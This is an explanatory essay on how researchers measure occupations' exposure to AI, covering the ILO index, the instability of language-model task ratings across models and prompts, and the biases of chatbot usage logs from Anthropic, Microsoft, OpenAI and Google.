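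Labour market experts then reviewed 608 of the tasks and changed the scores they disagreed with. For example, they cut welding from the respondents' average of 0.43 to 0.05 and raised estimating a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64. The researchers used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to propose final scores based on both sets and extend the corrections to the rest of the sample. Finally, a language model scored the 3,265 tasks in the international classification using these scores as examples, and the researchers reviewed by hand the 364 tasks whose scores had changed most since the first ILO index in 2023.

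The website eTrade for all quotes Pawel Gmyrek as saying that the team built "a tool grounded in real-world jobs." That is partly true. The respondents had jobs in the right broad groups, but for 91.5% of the tasks they did not report doing anything similar in their own work, and half of them never used generative AI. The experts' corrections were probably essential, as the score for welding suggests. The published scores are a language model's predictions, guided by these human judgements and corrected in places.

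An index without a tool weight still depends on assumptions about tools. A survey respondent who rates how far AI could automate record-keeping has to make an assumption about whether the AI can access the records. The ILO index includes that assumption in each score, so readers can't adjust it and recalculate the total as they can with the 2023 ratings, which label it separately.

### What "one in four" counts

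The ILO team also grouped occupations differently. For each occupation, they calculated the mean (μ) of its task scores and their standard deviation (σ), which measures how much the scores vary. They weighted all tasks equally because the international classification does not record how often workers do them. An occupation counts as exposed if it falls into one of four "gradients".

| Gradient | Average score | Condition on the spread | Example (μ, σ) |
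|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | μ of 0.6 or more | μ − σ at least 0.5 | Data entry clerks (0.70, 0.03) |
| 3 | μ from 0.5 to below 0.6 | μ + σ at least 0.5 | General receptionists (0.57, 0.17) |
| 2 | μ from 0.4 to below 0.5 | μ + σ at least 0.5 | Graphic and multimedia designers (0.49, 0.09) |
| 1 (lowest) | μ below 0.4 | μ + σ at least 0.5 | Car, taxi and van drivers (0.28, 0.23) |

Bookkeeping clerks, with an average of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.07, are in gradient 4. In the lower gradients, an occupation with a low average can still count as exposed if its tasks' scores vary widely. Drivers of cars, taxis and vans count because their average of 0.28 plus their standard deviation of 0.23 is just over 0.5. Policy administrators have a higher average, 0.42, but don't count because their tasks all have similar scores (σ = 0.06), which brings the total to only 0.48.

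The rationale is that a driver's job may include a few tasks that AI could largely take over, such as paperwork, and gradient 1 is meant to include jobs of which AI might change a small part. But as a result, a job in the exposed group doesn't necessarily score higher than one outside it.

The one-in-four figure is the 24% of the world's workers employed in the 112 occupations that fall into any of the four gradients. These include drivers and shop assistants as well as data entry clerks. Only 3.3% of the world's workers are in gradient 4, where AI could do much of nearly every task, and women are more likely than men to be among them. Gmyrek and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit on the employment AI could affect if employers everywhere adopted it fully. They expect AI to transform most of these jobs rather than eliminate them.

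Changing the grouping changes the total here too. The ILO's 2023 index sorted occupations into "automation", "augmentation" and "the big unknown", which together made up 31.5% of global employment. The total later fell to 24% because the team revised both the scores and the groups, not because AI became less capable. Some scores went down because two years of experience showed that tasks like taking meeting notes still need more human effort than the team first assumed.

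The ILO's figure is 34% for high-income countries and 11% for low-income countries. The 34% can't be compared directly with the 27.7% that the 2023 ratings give for the United States, because the US figure includes only occupations with a score above 0.5. If the ILO had counted only occupations with an average of at least 0.5 (gradients 3 and 4), its figure for high-income countries would have been 17.3%.

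## What changes when another model does the rating

A language model produced the ILO's published scores, and GPT-4 produced the ratings behind most US headcounts. Researchers use models mainly because there is so much to rate. O\*NET has nearly 19,000 tasks, and a model can rate them all cheaply under one set of instructions, then start again when the rubric changes. Henseke and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the human raters of Eloundou and colleagues on 66% of work activities, and many later researchers have used only GPT-4's ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, still used GPT-4's 2023 scores as its main measure and left out the human ratings. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), a guide from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, combines five sources, four of which used a language model to rate tasks or sort records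 of chatbot use.

Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes the economist Michelle Yin and two co-authors, who call this approach circular because the technology being studied is also used to measure its own reach. A language model bases its ratings on patterns in its training text rather than on observations of people at work. That text includes years of articles about the jobs AI will change, and if those articles exaggerate the change, the ratings are probably too high.

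Circularity would matter less if people and language models gave similar ratings, and to some extent they do. The British index that Henseke and colleagues built from language-model ratings has a correlation of 0.758 with the human raters' 2023 scores and 0.753 with GPT-4's scores from the same study. If the index reflected a bias peculiar to language models, it should have matched GPT-4's scores more closely. But the human raters in 2023 already knew OpenAI's models well, so they may have had much the same expectations as the articles.

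### One rubric and three newer models

*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) reapplied the 2023 rubric with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The task descriptions were identical, so only the rater changed. According to the summary in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across the models, a 3.6-fold difference, and agreement on the task labels ranged from 57% to 73%.

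The paper's abstract refers to mean exposure, but some accounts describe the range from 14% to 51% as a share of occupations. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* calls it the share of jobs at risk, and Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), calls it the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". Northwestern University gives the two quantities separately: 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks, and 3% to 51% of occupations at high risk. Both ranges end at 51%, which probably added to the confusion, but the mean varies 3.6-fold and the share of high-risk occupations varies seventeenfold.

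The means probably count direct exposure only. Yin's opinion piece uses that term, and the Financial Times reports that GPT-5's scores were on average about twice GPT-4's. GPT-4's average beta score was 0.34, so doubling it would put GPT-5 at about 0.68, above the top of the range. If the means do count only direct exposure, they aren't comparable with published beta scores.

For some occupations, the exposure estimate depends mostly on which model does the rating. The Financial Times reports that economists were 10% exposed in GPT-4's ratings, just over 50% in GPT-5's and 80% in Claude's. Claude gave high scores to jobs that involve managing people, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. Both readings of the rubric are possible. AI can draft a supervisor's rotas and reports, but raters are supposed to mark a task as unexposed if it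 needs a lot of human interaction, and the rubric doesn't define "a lot".

Yin and colleagues then checked whether the choice of rater affects research on employment. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between a more exposed group and a less exposed one. In data on individuals, the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on the rater. In data on counties, changing the rater turned a negative, statistically significant estimate into a positive, insignificant one. The IZA World of Labor piece describes the positive result as predicting employment gains, which is too strong, because an insignificant estimate is compatible with no effect.

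Random mistakes by the raters would not normally reverse a result like this. Let *x* be an occupation's true exposure, *e* the rater's error and *y* the change in employment. A researcher who sees only *x* + *e* estimates the slope

slope = [cov(x, y) + cov(e, y)] / var(x + e)

where cov is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and var is the variance. If the errors are random and unrelated to anything else, cov(e, y) is zero, and the extra variance in the denominator only pulls the estimate towards zero. But a model that overrates supervisory work makes the same error for every supervisor. If supervisors' employment grew for reasons unconnected with AI, cov(e, y) is positive and can outweigh a true negative effect. Yin and colleagues call this "non-classical" error. Collecting more employment data doesn't remove it.

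### Why the ranking holds better than the headcount

Henseke and colleagues studied the same problem with more raters. They took 44 work activities from a British survey, such as writing long documents or using physical strength, and paired each with 25 broad occupation groups, for 1,100 combinations. Nine models released between 2024 and 2026 rated every combination: five from OpenAI, three from Google and one GLM model. Each model gave a probability for each of the four labels instead of choosing one, so the ratings could reflect uncertainty.

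The nine models ranked the work similarly. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Mean exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 depending on the model, a much smaller spread than Yin and colleagues found. But the share of British jobs with exposure above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%.

Suppose one rater gives five equally common jobs scores of 0.58, 0.54, 0.47, 0.36 and 0.12, and a stricter rater scores each job 0.1 lower. The ranking stays the same, and the mean falls only from 0.41 to 0.31. But the share of jobs above 0.5 falls from 40% to zero, because the top two jobs were above 0.5 by less than 0.1.

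The half credit for tool-dependent tasks makes the headcount more fragile still. If *a* is again the directly exposed share of a job and *n* the share that is not exposed at all, the job passes the cut-off when

a + (1 − a − n) / 2 > 1/2, which simplifies to a > n

A job counts as exposed only if more of it is directly exposed than unexposed, and the tool-dependent part doesn't count either way. Charity grants officers counted as exposed because 35% of their time was directly exposed and 20% was unexposed. Raters differ most over borderline work, and a model that rates slightly fewer tasks as directly exposed can remove a whole occupation from the exposed list.

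Northwestern University quotes Yin as saying that the models' rankings "barely correlate", which is hard to reconcile with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. The format of the answer may explain part of the gap. When Henseke and colleagues had one of their models use the original rubric, which requires a single label, the results correlated at only 0.57 with the same model's probability ratings. Every pair of the nine models correlated more strongly than that on the newer rubric. The original rubric records even a slight preference for one label as a full choice of that label, so a small difference in judgment becomes a large difference in score.

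The British list is also easier to put in order. All nine models ranked physical strength and stamina at the bottom, and agreement on such clear cases raises the correlation. The models agreed less near the top, where media professionals ranked anywhere from 1st to 15th out of 78 occupations. So it seems safe to say that office work is more exposed than warehouse work whichever model does the rating, but not that one profession is more exposed than another ranked close to it.

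### Runs, prompts, versions and vendors

Language models can also give different answers to the same question because they normally choose their words partly at random. To account for this, *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) had GPT-4 and two Chinese models label each occupation eight times. Henseke and colleagues measured how much this randomness matters compared with other changes. In their results, a score of 1 would mean that two ratings order the 1,100 combinations identically, apart from chance differences in strictness.

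| What differs between two ratings | Consistency of the order |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 |
| Version of the model, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Vendor | 0.756 |
| Version of the model, within Google | 0.745 |

Repeating a rating with the same model, as the Chinese study did, addresses the smallest source of disagreement. Switching between versions of Google's Gemini changes the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model. A researcher who compares only the latest model from each company could therefore miss much of the disagreement.

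Newer versions do not consistently give higher scores. Mean exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.29 across three generations of Gemini, while for OpenAI's models it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. This weakens a suggestion in the Financial Times that newer models give higher ratings because they have more information about what AI can do, though it may be true of GPT-5 compared with GPT-4.

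### Carrying the disagreement into an estimate

Henseke and colleagues do not pick a winner among the nine models. They convert the scores to percentile ranks, run every analysis nine times and report all nine results. They also average the results and widen the margin of error to reflect the disagreement, with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for missing data:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/9) × B

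Here *W* is the average sampling variance, which comes from observing a limited number of people or adverts, and *B* is the variance of the nine estimates around their mean. If the estimate is the same with all nine raters, *B* is zero and the margin of error doesn't change.

Changing the rater barely changes the estimates for pay. Henseke and colleagues compared occupations a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking. From 2023 to early 2026, the more exposed occupation's pay advantage was about 2% smaller than in 2022. The nine estimates ranged from 1.8% to 2.2%, and disagreement between raters accounted for about a twentieth of the total variance. The pay advantage was already shrinking before ChatGPT, so these estimates do not show that AI lowered anyone's pay.

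For job adverts, the same comparison gives about 13% fewer new adverts after 2022, and the estimate is negative under all nine raters. But the data has over a million combinations of occupation, area and quarter, so sampling error is small and disagreement between raters makes up 92% of the variance. When Henseke and colleagues allowed for remote work, which could also explain the fall, seven raters gave significantly positive estimates and two gave slightly negative ones. The average was positive but not significantly different from zero, and the raters' share of the variance rose to 98%.

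Exposure and remote work are so highly correlated (0.82) that little variation in exposure remains after controlling for remote work. The nine raters agree that office jobs are exposed, but the remote-work measure mostly captures office jobs too, so much of the remaining variation is in what the raters disagree about. A researcher who used only one rater could have published a precise positive effect or no effect, and nothing in the results would have shown that the finding depended on the choice of rater.

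Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's wider margin covers only disagreement among these nine models, because they chose the models deliberately rather than at random from all possible raters. The nine separate results are probably more useful than the pooled figure, because they show whether the spread comes from one unusual rater or a real split among the models.

### Whether a narrower question solves the problem

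Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found far more agreement when they asked something narrower. They wanted to know how feasible it is to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error and receives rewards for good results. A model first decides whether the task requires a physical body. If it does, the score is zero. Otherwise, the model gives eight scores from 1 to 10 for features such as whether software can check the result and whether developers can simulate the setting cheaply. The average of the eight becomes a score from 0 to 100:

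task score = (average − 1) / 9 × 100

Three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, rated the same O\*NET tasks. The other two models' occupation scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.971 and 0.965. Mean scores were also close, at 29.0 for Gemini, 29.3 for GPT and 33.1 for GLM. The highest mean was 14% above the lowest, compared with a 3.6-fold difference on the 2023 rubric.

Some of this agreement comes from easy cases. About 44% of tasks fail the physical test in the main ratings and score zero, and the models agree on that test for 94% to 95% of tasks. Agreement that dishwashers and stonemasons score zero can produce a high correlation even if the models disagree about office work. This effect is large in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's comparison of their index with GPT-4's 2023 beta scores, where the correlation is 0.912 over all tasks but only 0.379 over the tasks that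 pass the physical test. Averaging also raises the correlation between models, because errors partly cancel across the eight scores and cancel further when task scores are combined into occupation scores. For single tasks, the correlations between the three models are lower, at 0.87 to 0.90.

Still, those task-level correlations are high, and easy cases alone can't readily explain why the means are so close. Breaking a vague question into smaller ones probably leaves raters less to interpret. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) divides the question differently, separating technical feasibility from risks such as legal liability and physical safety. That should help with a task like supervision, where one rater may judge what AI could do and another what an employer would allow.

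The two studies used different models and asked different questions, so measuring how much of the improvement is due to the rubric would require the same models to rate the same tasks under both the old rubric and the new one. A rubric can also become clearer because it measures something else. A sharper rubric seems worth having, but it helps only readers who are interested in what it measures. Musicians and chief executives score high on the 2023 ratings but low on trainability, while power plant operators show the reverse pattern. Near-perfect agreement about which tasks suit reinforcement learning is not evidence of how much time a chatbot saves a chief executive today.

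### Several raters and retrieved evidence

Yin and colleagues recommend reporting results from several models. Averaging them also makes the order more reliable. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Henseke and colleagues found a value of 0.75 for one rater. That implies 0.96 for nine raters, which matches their result. Using more raters helps this much because most of the disagreement is specific to one model and one piece of work. Only 11% of it comes from consistent differences between vendors, and 17% from differences between versions.

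Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. Henseke and colleagues write a rating as the sum of true exposure, a shared error, the rater's own tendency and an error specific to that piece of work. Adding raters shrinks the last two, but a panel cannot distinguish the shared error from true exposure. If every model has learned from the same articles exaggerating what AI can do, averaging nine of them will still overstate exposure. The average level also depends on which models are in the panel. Adding two that give lower ratings would reduce it even if the technology and the jobs stayed the same.

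BLS avoids the problem of differing score levels by converting each source's scores to percentile ranks, taking medians and sorting occupations into four categories from low to very high. It warns that ratings made by a model depend on the model and prompt. Ranking the scores is sensible because their order is more reliable than their size. But the categories, like Felten and colleagues' standardised scores, cannot show how many workers are exposed.

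Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, propose requiring raters to use evidence. The paper is by the same team as *Who Counts as Exposed?* and uses a similar method. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 1 changed the label for more than 20% of tasks without evidence and fewer than 1.6% with it.

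That is an impressive gain in stability, but it only shows that one model disagrees with itself less, which was the smallest problem in the British results. It matters more whether evidence brings different models' ratings closer together. A stable rating can also be wrong. News coverage is thin for many physical occupations, and journalists have their own enthusiasms, so retrieved evidence may replace one shared error with another. The clearest advantage of retrieved evidence is that a reader can open the passages and see why a task got its label.

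Mouchel and colleagues also tested whether the new labels were better by asking judges to choose between the labels made with and without evidence on tasks where the two differed. The abstract says that both language models and people preferred the evidence-based label over 72% of the time, but the detailed human result is 70.1%, against 24.3% for the other label. The five human judges were authors and members of their research group. They did not see which method produced each label, and they agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The result is modest support for retrieved evidence, and it also shows that even people who know the rubric well disagree about the right label.

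### Dated re-runs and human checks

AI changes so quickly that any rating needs a date, and Mouchel and colleagues want researchers to repeat the ratings regularly. But a new rater applies a different level of strictness. Yin and colleagues warn that running the old rubric with a new model biases the new scores relative to the old ones. If mean exposure doubles between two editions of an index, the technology may have improved, or the new model may be a more lenient rater.

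To help separate these, the old and new models could both rate the same tasks under the same description of what AI can do. The difference between their ratings would estimate the change in strictness. This requires the old model to remain available, which is a good reason to use open-weight models, as Mouchel and colleagues do. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whereas a company can withdraw or alter a model that it runs on its own servers.

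The new model's training data may also include reports of how people use AI, in which case its ratings would partly reflect adoption. To check for this, Henseke and colleagues tested whether scores from later models rose most for tasks people already used Claude for. They found a significant shift in one of six comparisons, between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It could mean that the later model had learned from reports of use, or that it was better at judging the work.

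Human checks can correct the level of a model's scores as well as their order. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that economists who use model output as a measurement need to combine it with a small validation sample. Suppose a model's average score is 0.40 over all tasks. On a random sample of 300 tasks, its average is 0.42, while careful checking gives 0.30. The model's scores are about 0.12 too high, so the corrected average over all tasks is 0.28.

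The correction depends on accurate checks, and asking more people for their ratings may not be enough when agreement even within a research group is only 0.36. Timing workers on the sampled tasks, with and without AI, would be much better, because the rubric concerns how long a task takes at equal quality, and researchers can measure both time and quality. This would be expensive, and the results would go out of date, but the sample need not be huge. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 across tasks, 300 tasks are enough to estimate its average error to within about 0.05, although far too few to correct each occupation's score.

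## What records of chatbot use show

A usage log records what people have asked a chatbot to do, so nobody has to guess whether AI could help with a task. The task counts still depend on a language model, which sorts the conversations by task, and the log covers only people who chose one company's product.

### From a conversation to a count

Companies study chatbot use by sampling conversations, and the results can depend on which days they sample. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, relied on seven-day samples until June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) began sampling some conversations every day. In the daily data, personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. Google's study of its Gemini products used a sample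 from 6 to 19 April, which includes the US tax deadline. If Gemini's users behave like Claude's, tax preparation looks more common in Google's data than it would in most other weeks.

Researchers then remove identifying details and publish only totals large enough to protect individual users. This hides rare uses and people's jobs. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify users' occupations.

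Next, a language model matches each conversation to an entry in O\*NET. *Where can AI be used?*, a 2026 comparison of these methods, describes Claude sorting conversations through a three-level hierarchy of tasks. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, instead describe a program that picks the task whose wording is closest to the conversation. The hierarchy seems more likely, because Anthropic (2026) says it produces its measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts.

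The instructions for matching chats to tasks can change the result as much as a rubric can. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) gave a model a brief summary of each chat and a few candidate tasks, and told it to reject only tasks with "NO conceivable connection" to the summary. In the paper's example, calculating an equilibrium constant matches a task about calculating amounts of chemicals. With a stricter instruction, the same conversations would show fewer tasks in use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) let the model decline to choose a match, and 18.7% of work-related conversations were labelled unclear or outside the list of activities.

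Finally, researchers add up the matched tasks by occupation. The total for an occupation counts conversations that resemble its listed tasks, whoever started them. If a nurse asks for help with a database query, the conversation may count towards database administrators.

### Records from four companies

The main studies differ in whose conversations they cover, when people had them and how finely the researchers sorted them.

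| Product | Users covered | Sample | Period | Unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Users of the Claude website, and developers and firms that connect to Claude through its programming interface (API) | 1 million conversations | February 2026 | O\*NET task |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Users of the public Bing Copilot chatbot | About 200,000 conversations | 2024 | Intermediate work activity, which many occupations can share |
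| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | ChatGPT users | About 1 million conversations | Published in 2025 | Intermediate work activity, reported in broader groups |
| Gemini (Google) | Users of the Gemini app, AI Mode and the Gemini API | 14.65 million interactions | 6–19 April 2026 | O\*NET task |

The Copilot study, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also considered how successfully AI did each activity, and combined this with data on which occupations involve that activity. The conversations it analysed date from 2024, when people mostly used AI by chatting with it. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out with little supervision.

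The Gemini study is the largest. Google matched Gemini interactions to work tasks and, for private use, to the activities in a national survey of how Americans spend their time. LeadDev reports that an automated classifier separated work from other use. This adds another judgement, because a request for a polite letter could be either. Gemini use appeared in 68% of detailed occupations, which account for just over 88% of US employment. But TechInformed reports that in the median occupation with any recorded use, only 21% of tasks passed Google's threshold. Google's economists told Axios that people mostly use Gemini as a collaborator and don't hand over whole jobs to it.

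People use AI for tasks in occupations that employ 88% of workers, and in a typical one of these occupations they use it for about a fifth of the tasks. A headline could accurately report either figure, but neither shows how many workers use Gemini, because a conversation counts towards an occupation even if the person typing has a different job.

### How Anthropic calculates observed exposure

Anthropic's best-known score combines its usage log with the 2023 ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, call it observed exposure and intend it to show which feasible tasks people already use AI for at work, with more weight on automation. In simplified form,

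observed exposure = Σ (share of working time × feasible × in use × automation weight)

- *Feasible* is 1 if the 2023 ratings label the task as directly exposed or tool-dependent, and 0 otherwise. The score therefore shares an input with the rated indices.
- *In use* is 1 if the task appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory used data from August and November 2025.
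- The *automation weight* is 1 if Claude does the task in a fully automated way and one half if it helps a person do it. Tasks with both kinds of use fall in between.
- The *share of working time* gives more weight to tasks that take up more of the job.

Suppose a customer service worker spends 50% of the day answering routine emails, which the employer has automated with Claude, 30% investigating complaints with Claude's help, and 20% meeting customers in person. Automated work counts fully, assisted work counts half, and work without Claude counts as zero, so observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. If too few people use Claude for complaints to reach the minimum for that task to count, the score falls to 0.50, even though this worker's day hasn't changed.

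The minimum is hard to set well because use can be absent for many reasons. The 2023 ratings label authorising drug refills as directly exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory did not observe Claude doing it. They suggest that legal constraints, software requirements or the need for human checks can delay such use. Massenkoff and McCrory also split conversations among O\*NET tasks that have nearly the same meaning. This avoids counting a conversation more than once, but it could leave each task below the minimum even when their combined total would pass it.

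Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge "judgment calls involved at every step", and report that the ranking of occupations barely changes when they make other choices. That is reassuring for anyone who needs only a ranking, but it doesn't show that the percentages, which are what most people quote, are equally stable.

The most quoted comparison concerns computer and mathematical occupations, where language models could speed up 94% of tasks but Claude covered only 33%. Some of this gap arises because augmentation gets half weight, so coverage would be only about 47% even if people used Claude for every feasible task but always stayed involved. The remaining gap includes work that people do with ChatGPT, Gemini or other products. The comparison therefore shows how much of the feasible work appears in Claude's records, discounted for human involvement, and is a poor guide to how much feasible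 work people still do without AI.

Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, and data entry keyers have 67%. About 30% of US workers are in occupations with zero coverage, such as cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Zero coverage means that none of an occupation's tasks passed both the feasibility filter and the minimum, so people in these jobs can still use AI. In a December 2024 survey that Yin and Ogut cite, about 12% of workers in a broad group that includes food preparation had used generative AI at work in the past month.

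Anthropic has published newer usage data since March 2026, but the March scores still seem to be the latest version of observed exposure. A January 2026 report by Anthropic had tried a different measure, which weights tasks by how often Claude succeeds at them and how important they are to the job. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), published in September, rates robots' ability to do physical work and does not update the usage scores. It estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks.

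### Whose work the records contain

To measure platform selection, Yin and Ogut divide an occupation's share of conversations by its share of US employment:

platform ratio = share of conversations / share of employment

A ratio of 1 means the occupation is as common in the conversations as in the workforce. The table shows the ratio for six of the 22 major occupation groups. "Consumer" refers to the Claude website and "enterprise" to the API. All shares are percentages.

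| Occupation group | Share of jobs | Share of consumer conversations | Share of enterprise conversations | Consumer ratio | Enterprise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4 | 32.3 | 51.7 | 9.5 | 15.2 |
| Education and library | 5.8 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative | 11.8 | 9.4 | 17.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Management | 7.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
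| Transport and moving goods | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A larger sample would not fix these differences, because ten times as many Claude conversations would still measure only the habits of Claude's users, though more precisely.

The mix also changes over time. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, fourteen months apart, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking, although the two rankings had a correlation of 0.85. Yin and Ogut attribute much of this to different users brought in by new products, such as the coding tool Claude Code. Some of the change came from existing work moving between channels. Anthropic reports that coding shifted from the Claude website to the API between November 2025 and February 2026, so a smaller share of coding on the website does not necessarily mean that programmers were using Claude less.

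*AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compared an earlier release of data on Claude use with seven exposure measures and found that use was far more concentrated than the scores implied. Programmers and software developers accounted for over 13% of use. The measures ranked occupations in broadly the same order as Claude use did, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.64, but none explained more than about 13% of the variation in use across occupations.

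The platform ratio can also mislead because it treats the occupation assigned to a conversation as the user's own. In a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, Anthropic found that 23% worked in management, yet management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers therefore appear underrepresented on Claude when measured by sessions, but the survey results suggest that they are heavily overrepresented and mostly use Claude for other tasks. OpenAI describes the same behaviour among marketers, who can now troubleshoot a website or write a simple script without waiting for a developer.

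The two sources agree much more closely on computing. About 30% of the survey respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, close to that group's share of conversations. The survey excludes infrequent users and includes only people who chose to answer, but it supports the view that software workers are far more common among Claude users than in the workforce. For other groups, the ratio may reflect what people ask about more than what jobs they hold.

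### What reweighting does to employment estimates

Platform selection matters most when researchers treat usage scores as a fixed property of each occupation. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) used Anthropic's data to study wages and employment in 321 occupations. To see how much such results depend on the platform, Yin and Ogut repeated the same analysis, changing only the exposure score.

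One study used 13.1 million individual records from the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024 to compare how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations. It standardised every exposure score, so each estimate is the change in the employment rate associated with a score one standard deviation higher. It then divided two of the scores by the platform ratio, which is meant to make them representative of the workforce.

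| Exposure score | Estimate before reweighting | Estimate after reweighting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's observed exposure | −0.139 percentage points | −0.010 | 93% |
| Microsoft's Copilot score | −0.191 percentage points | −0.110 | 42% |

After reweighting, the estimate from observed exposure is indistinguishable from zero, while the Copilot estimate remains statistically significant. Yin and Ogut point out that Copilot's occupational mix is closer to the workforce's, so it needs less correction. The choice of data matters even without reweighting, as the estimates from the eight scores they left unweighted range from −0.116 to −0.222, a 1.9-fold difference.

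They conclude that the true effect lies between the original estimate and the reweighted one. This holds only if the choice of tasks within each occupation biases the estimate in the same direction as the mix of occupations does, which they acknowledge current data can't confirm.

A more basic problem with dividing observed exposure by the platform ratio is that once a task passes the minimum, further conversations about it do not raise coverage. Programmers may have ten times as many conversations as their share of employment would suggest, but that does not make their coverage ten times too high. Suppose one occupation has 60% coverage and a platform ratio of 6, and another has 5% coverage and a ratio of 0.1. Dividing gives 0.10 for the first and 0.50 for the second, so the occupation with 5% coverage looks five times as exposed as the one with 60%.

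Reweighting moves customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top of the ranking, while statistical assistants fall 340 places. Cashiers are unlikely to be among the workers most exposed to language models. Their modest score probably became a large one because the method divided it by a very small ratio. The 93% reduction is therefore good evidence that the employment estimate is fragile, but weak evidence that platform selection accounts for 93% of that estimate.

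Differences in who uses Claude probably affect observed exposure mainly through the minimum amount of use a task needs to be counted. If few cooks use Claude, their tasks may never reach that minimum, however useful Claude is to the cooks who do use it. A better correction would lower the minimum for occupations with few users, but that requires knowing how many users each occupation has.

The relationship between exposure and official projections of job growth shows the same sensitivity. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects somewhat slower growth in occupations with higher observed exposure. In Yin and Ogut's version, an exposure score one standard deviation higher is associated with projected ten-year growth 0.70 percentage points lower, or 0.38 points lower after reweighting. With raw ChatGPT data, it is associated with growth 1.74 points higher.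 The ChatGPT figure deserves little weight because the public data cover only broad occupation groups, so every detailed occupation within a group gets the same value.

### Why consumer and enterprise data can disagree in sign

Yin and Ogut write that all ten of their employment estimates are negative, but they also write that estimates from enterprise data are positive. Both statements are correct because they refer to different calculations.

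For the ten estimates, the enterprise score is each occupation's share of API conversations, which gives −0.144 with data from August 2025 and −0.152 with data from February 2026. For the other calculation, Yin and Ogut rebuilt Anthropic's observed exposure separately for consumer and enterprise use, with a smaller sample of workers. The consumer versions give estimates between −0.076 and −0.098, and the enterprise versions between +0.015 and +0.055.

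None of the positive estimates is statistically significant. The largest has a standard error of 0.044, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.14. The consumer data point to a small fall in employment, while the enterprise data show no clear effect, so calling this a reversal overstates the difference.

Two logs could produce opposite signs for the relationship between exposure and employment, even with the same employment figures. For example, a workforce might have equal numbers of programmers, teachers and drivers. The employment rate rises by 1 percentage point among programmers, falls by 2 points among teachers and stays the same among drivers. If their exposure scores are 3, 3 and 0 in the consumer log, the estimated relationship is negative, because the fall among teachers outweighs the rise among programmers. If the scores are 5, 1 and 0 in the enterprise log, the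 relationship is positive, because programmers are now much more exposed than the other two groups. The real logs differ in a similar way, since education makes up 13.5% of consumer conversations but only 3.1% of enterprise ones.

In this example, the score picks up employment changes that may have nothing to do with AI. The same thing happens when a rater overrates supervisory work and supervisors' employment grows for other reasons. Imprecision alone would only pull the estimate towards zero, so if the difference in sign is more than chance, it probably comes from other causes of employment change that happen to be correlated with the platform's mix of work.

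Yin and Ogut argue that the user base is the only relevant difference between the website and enterprise channels, because both use the same classifier and family of models. But the channels also record work differently. Anthropic explains that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. One programmer's afternoon may produce many entries in the enterprise data, while a teacher's long conversation on the website produces one. The computing share of enterprise conversations therefore depends on how work is counted as well as on the number of programmers.

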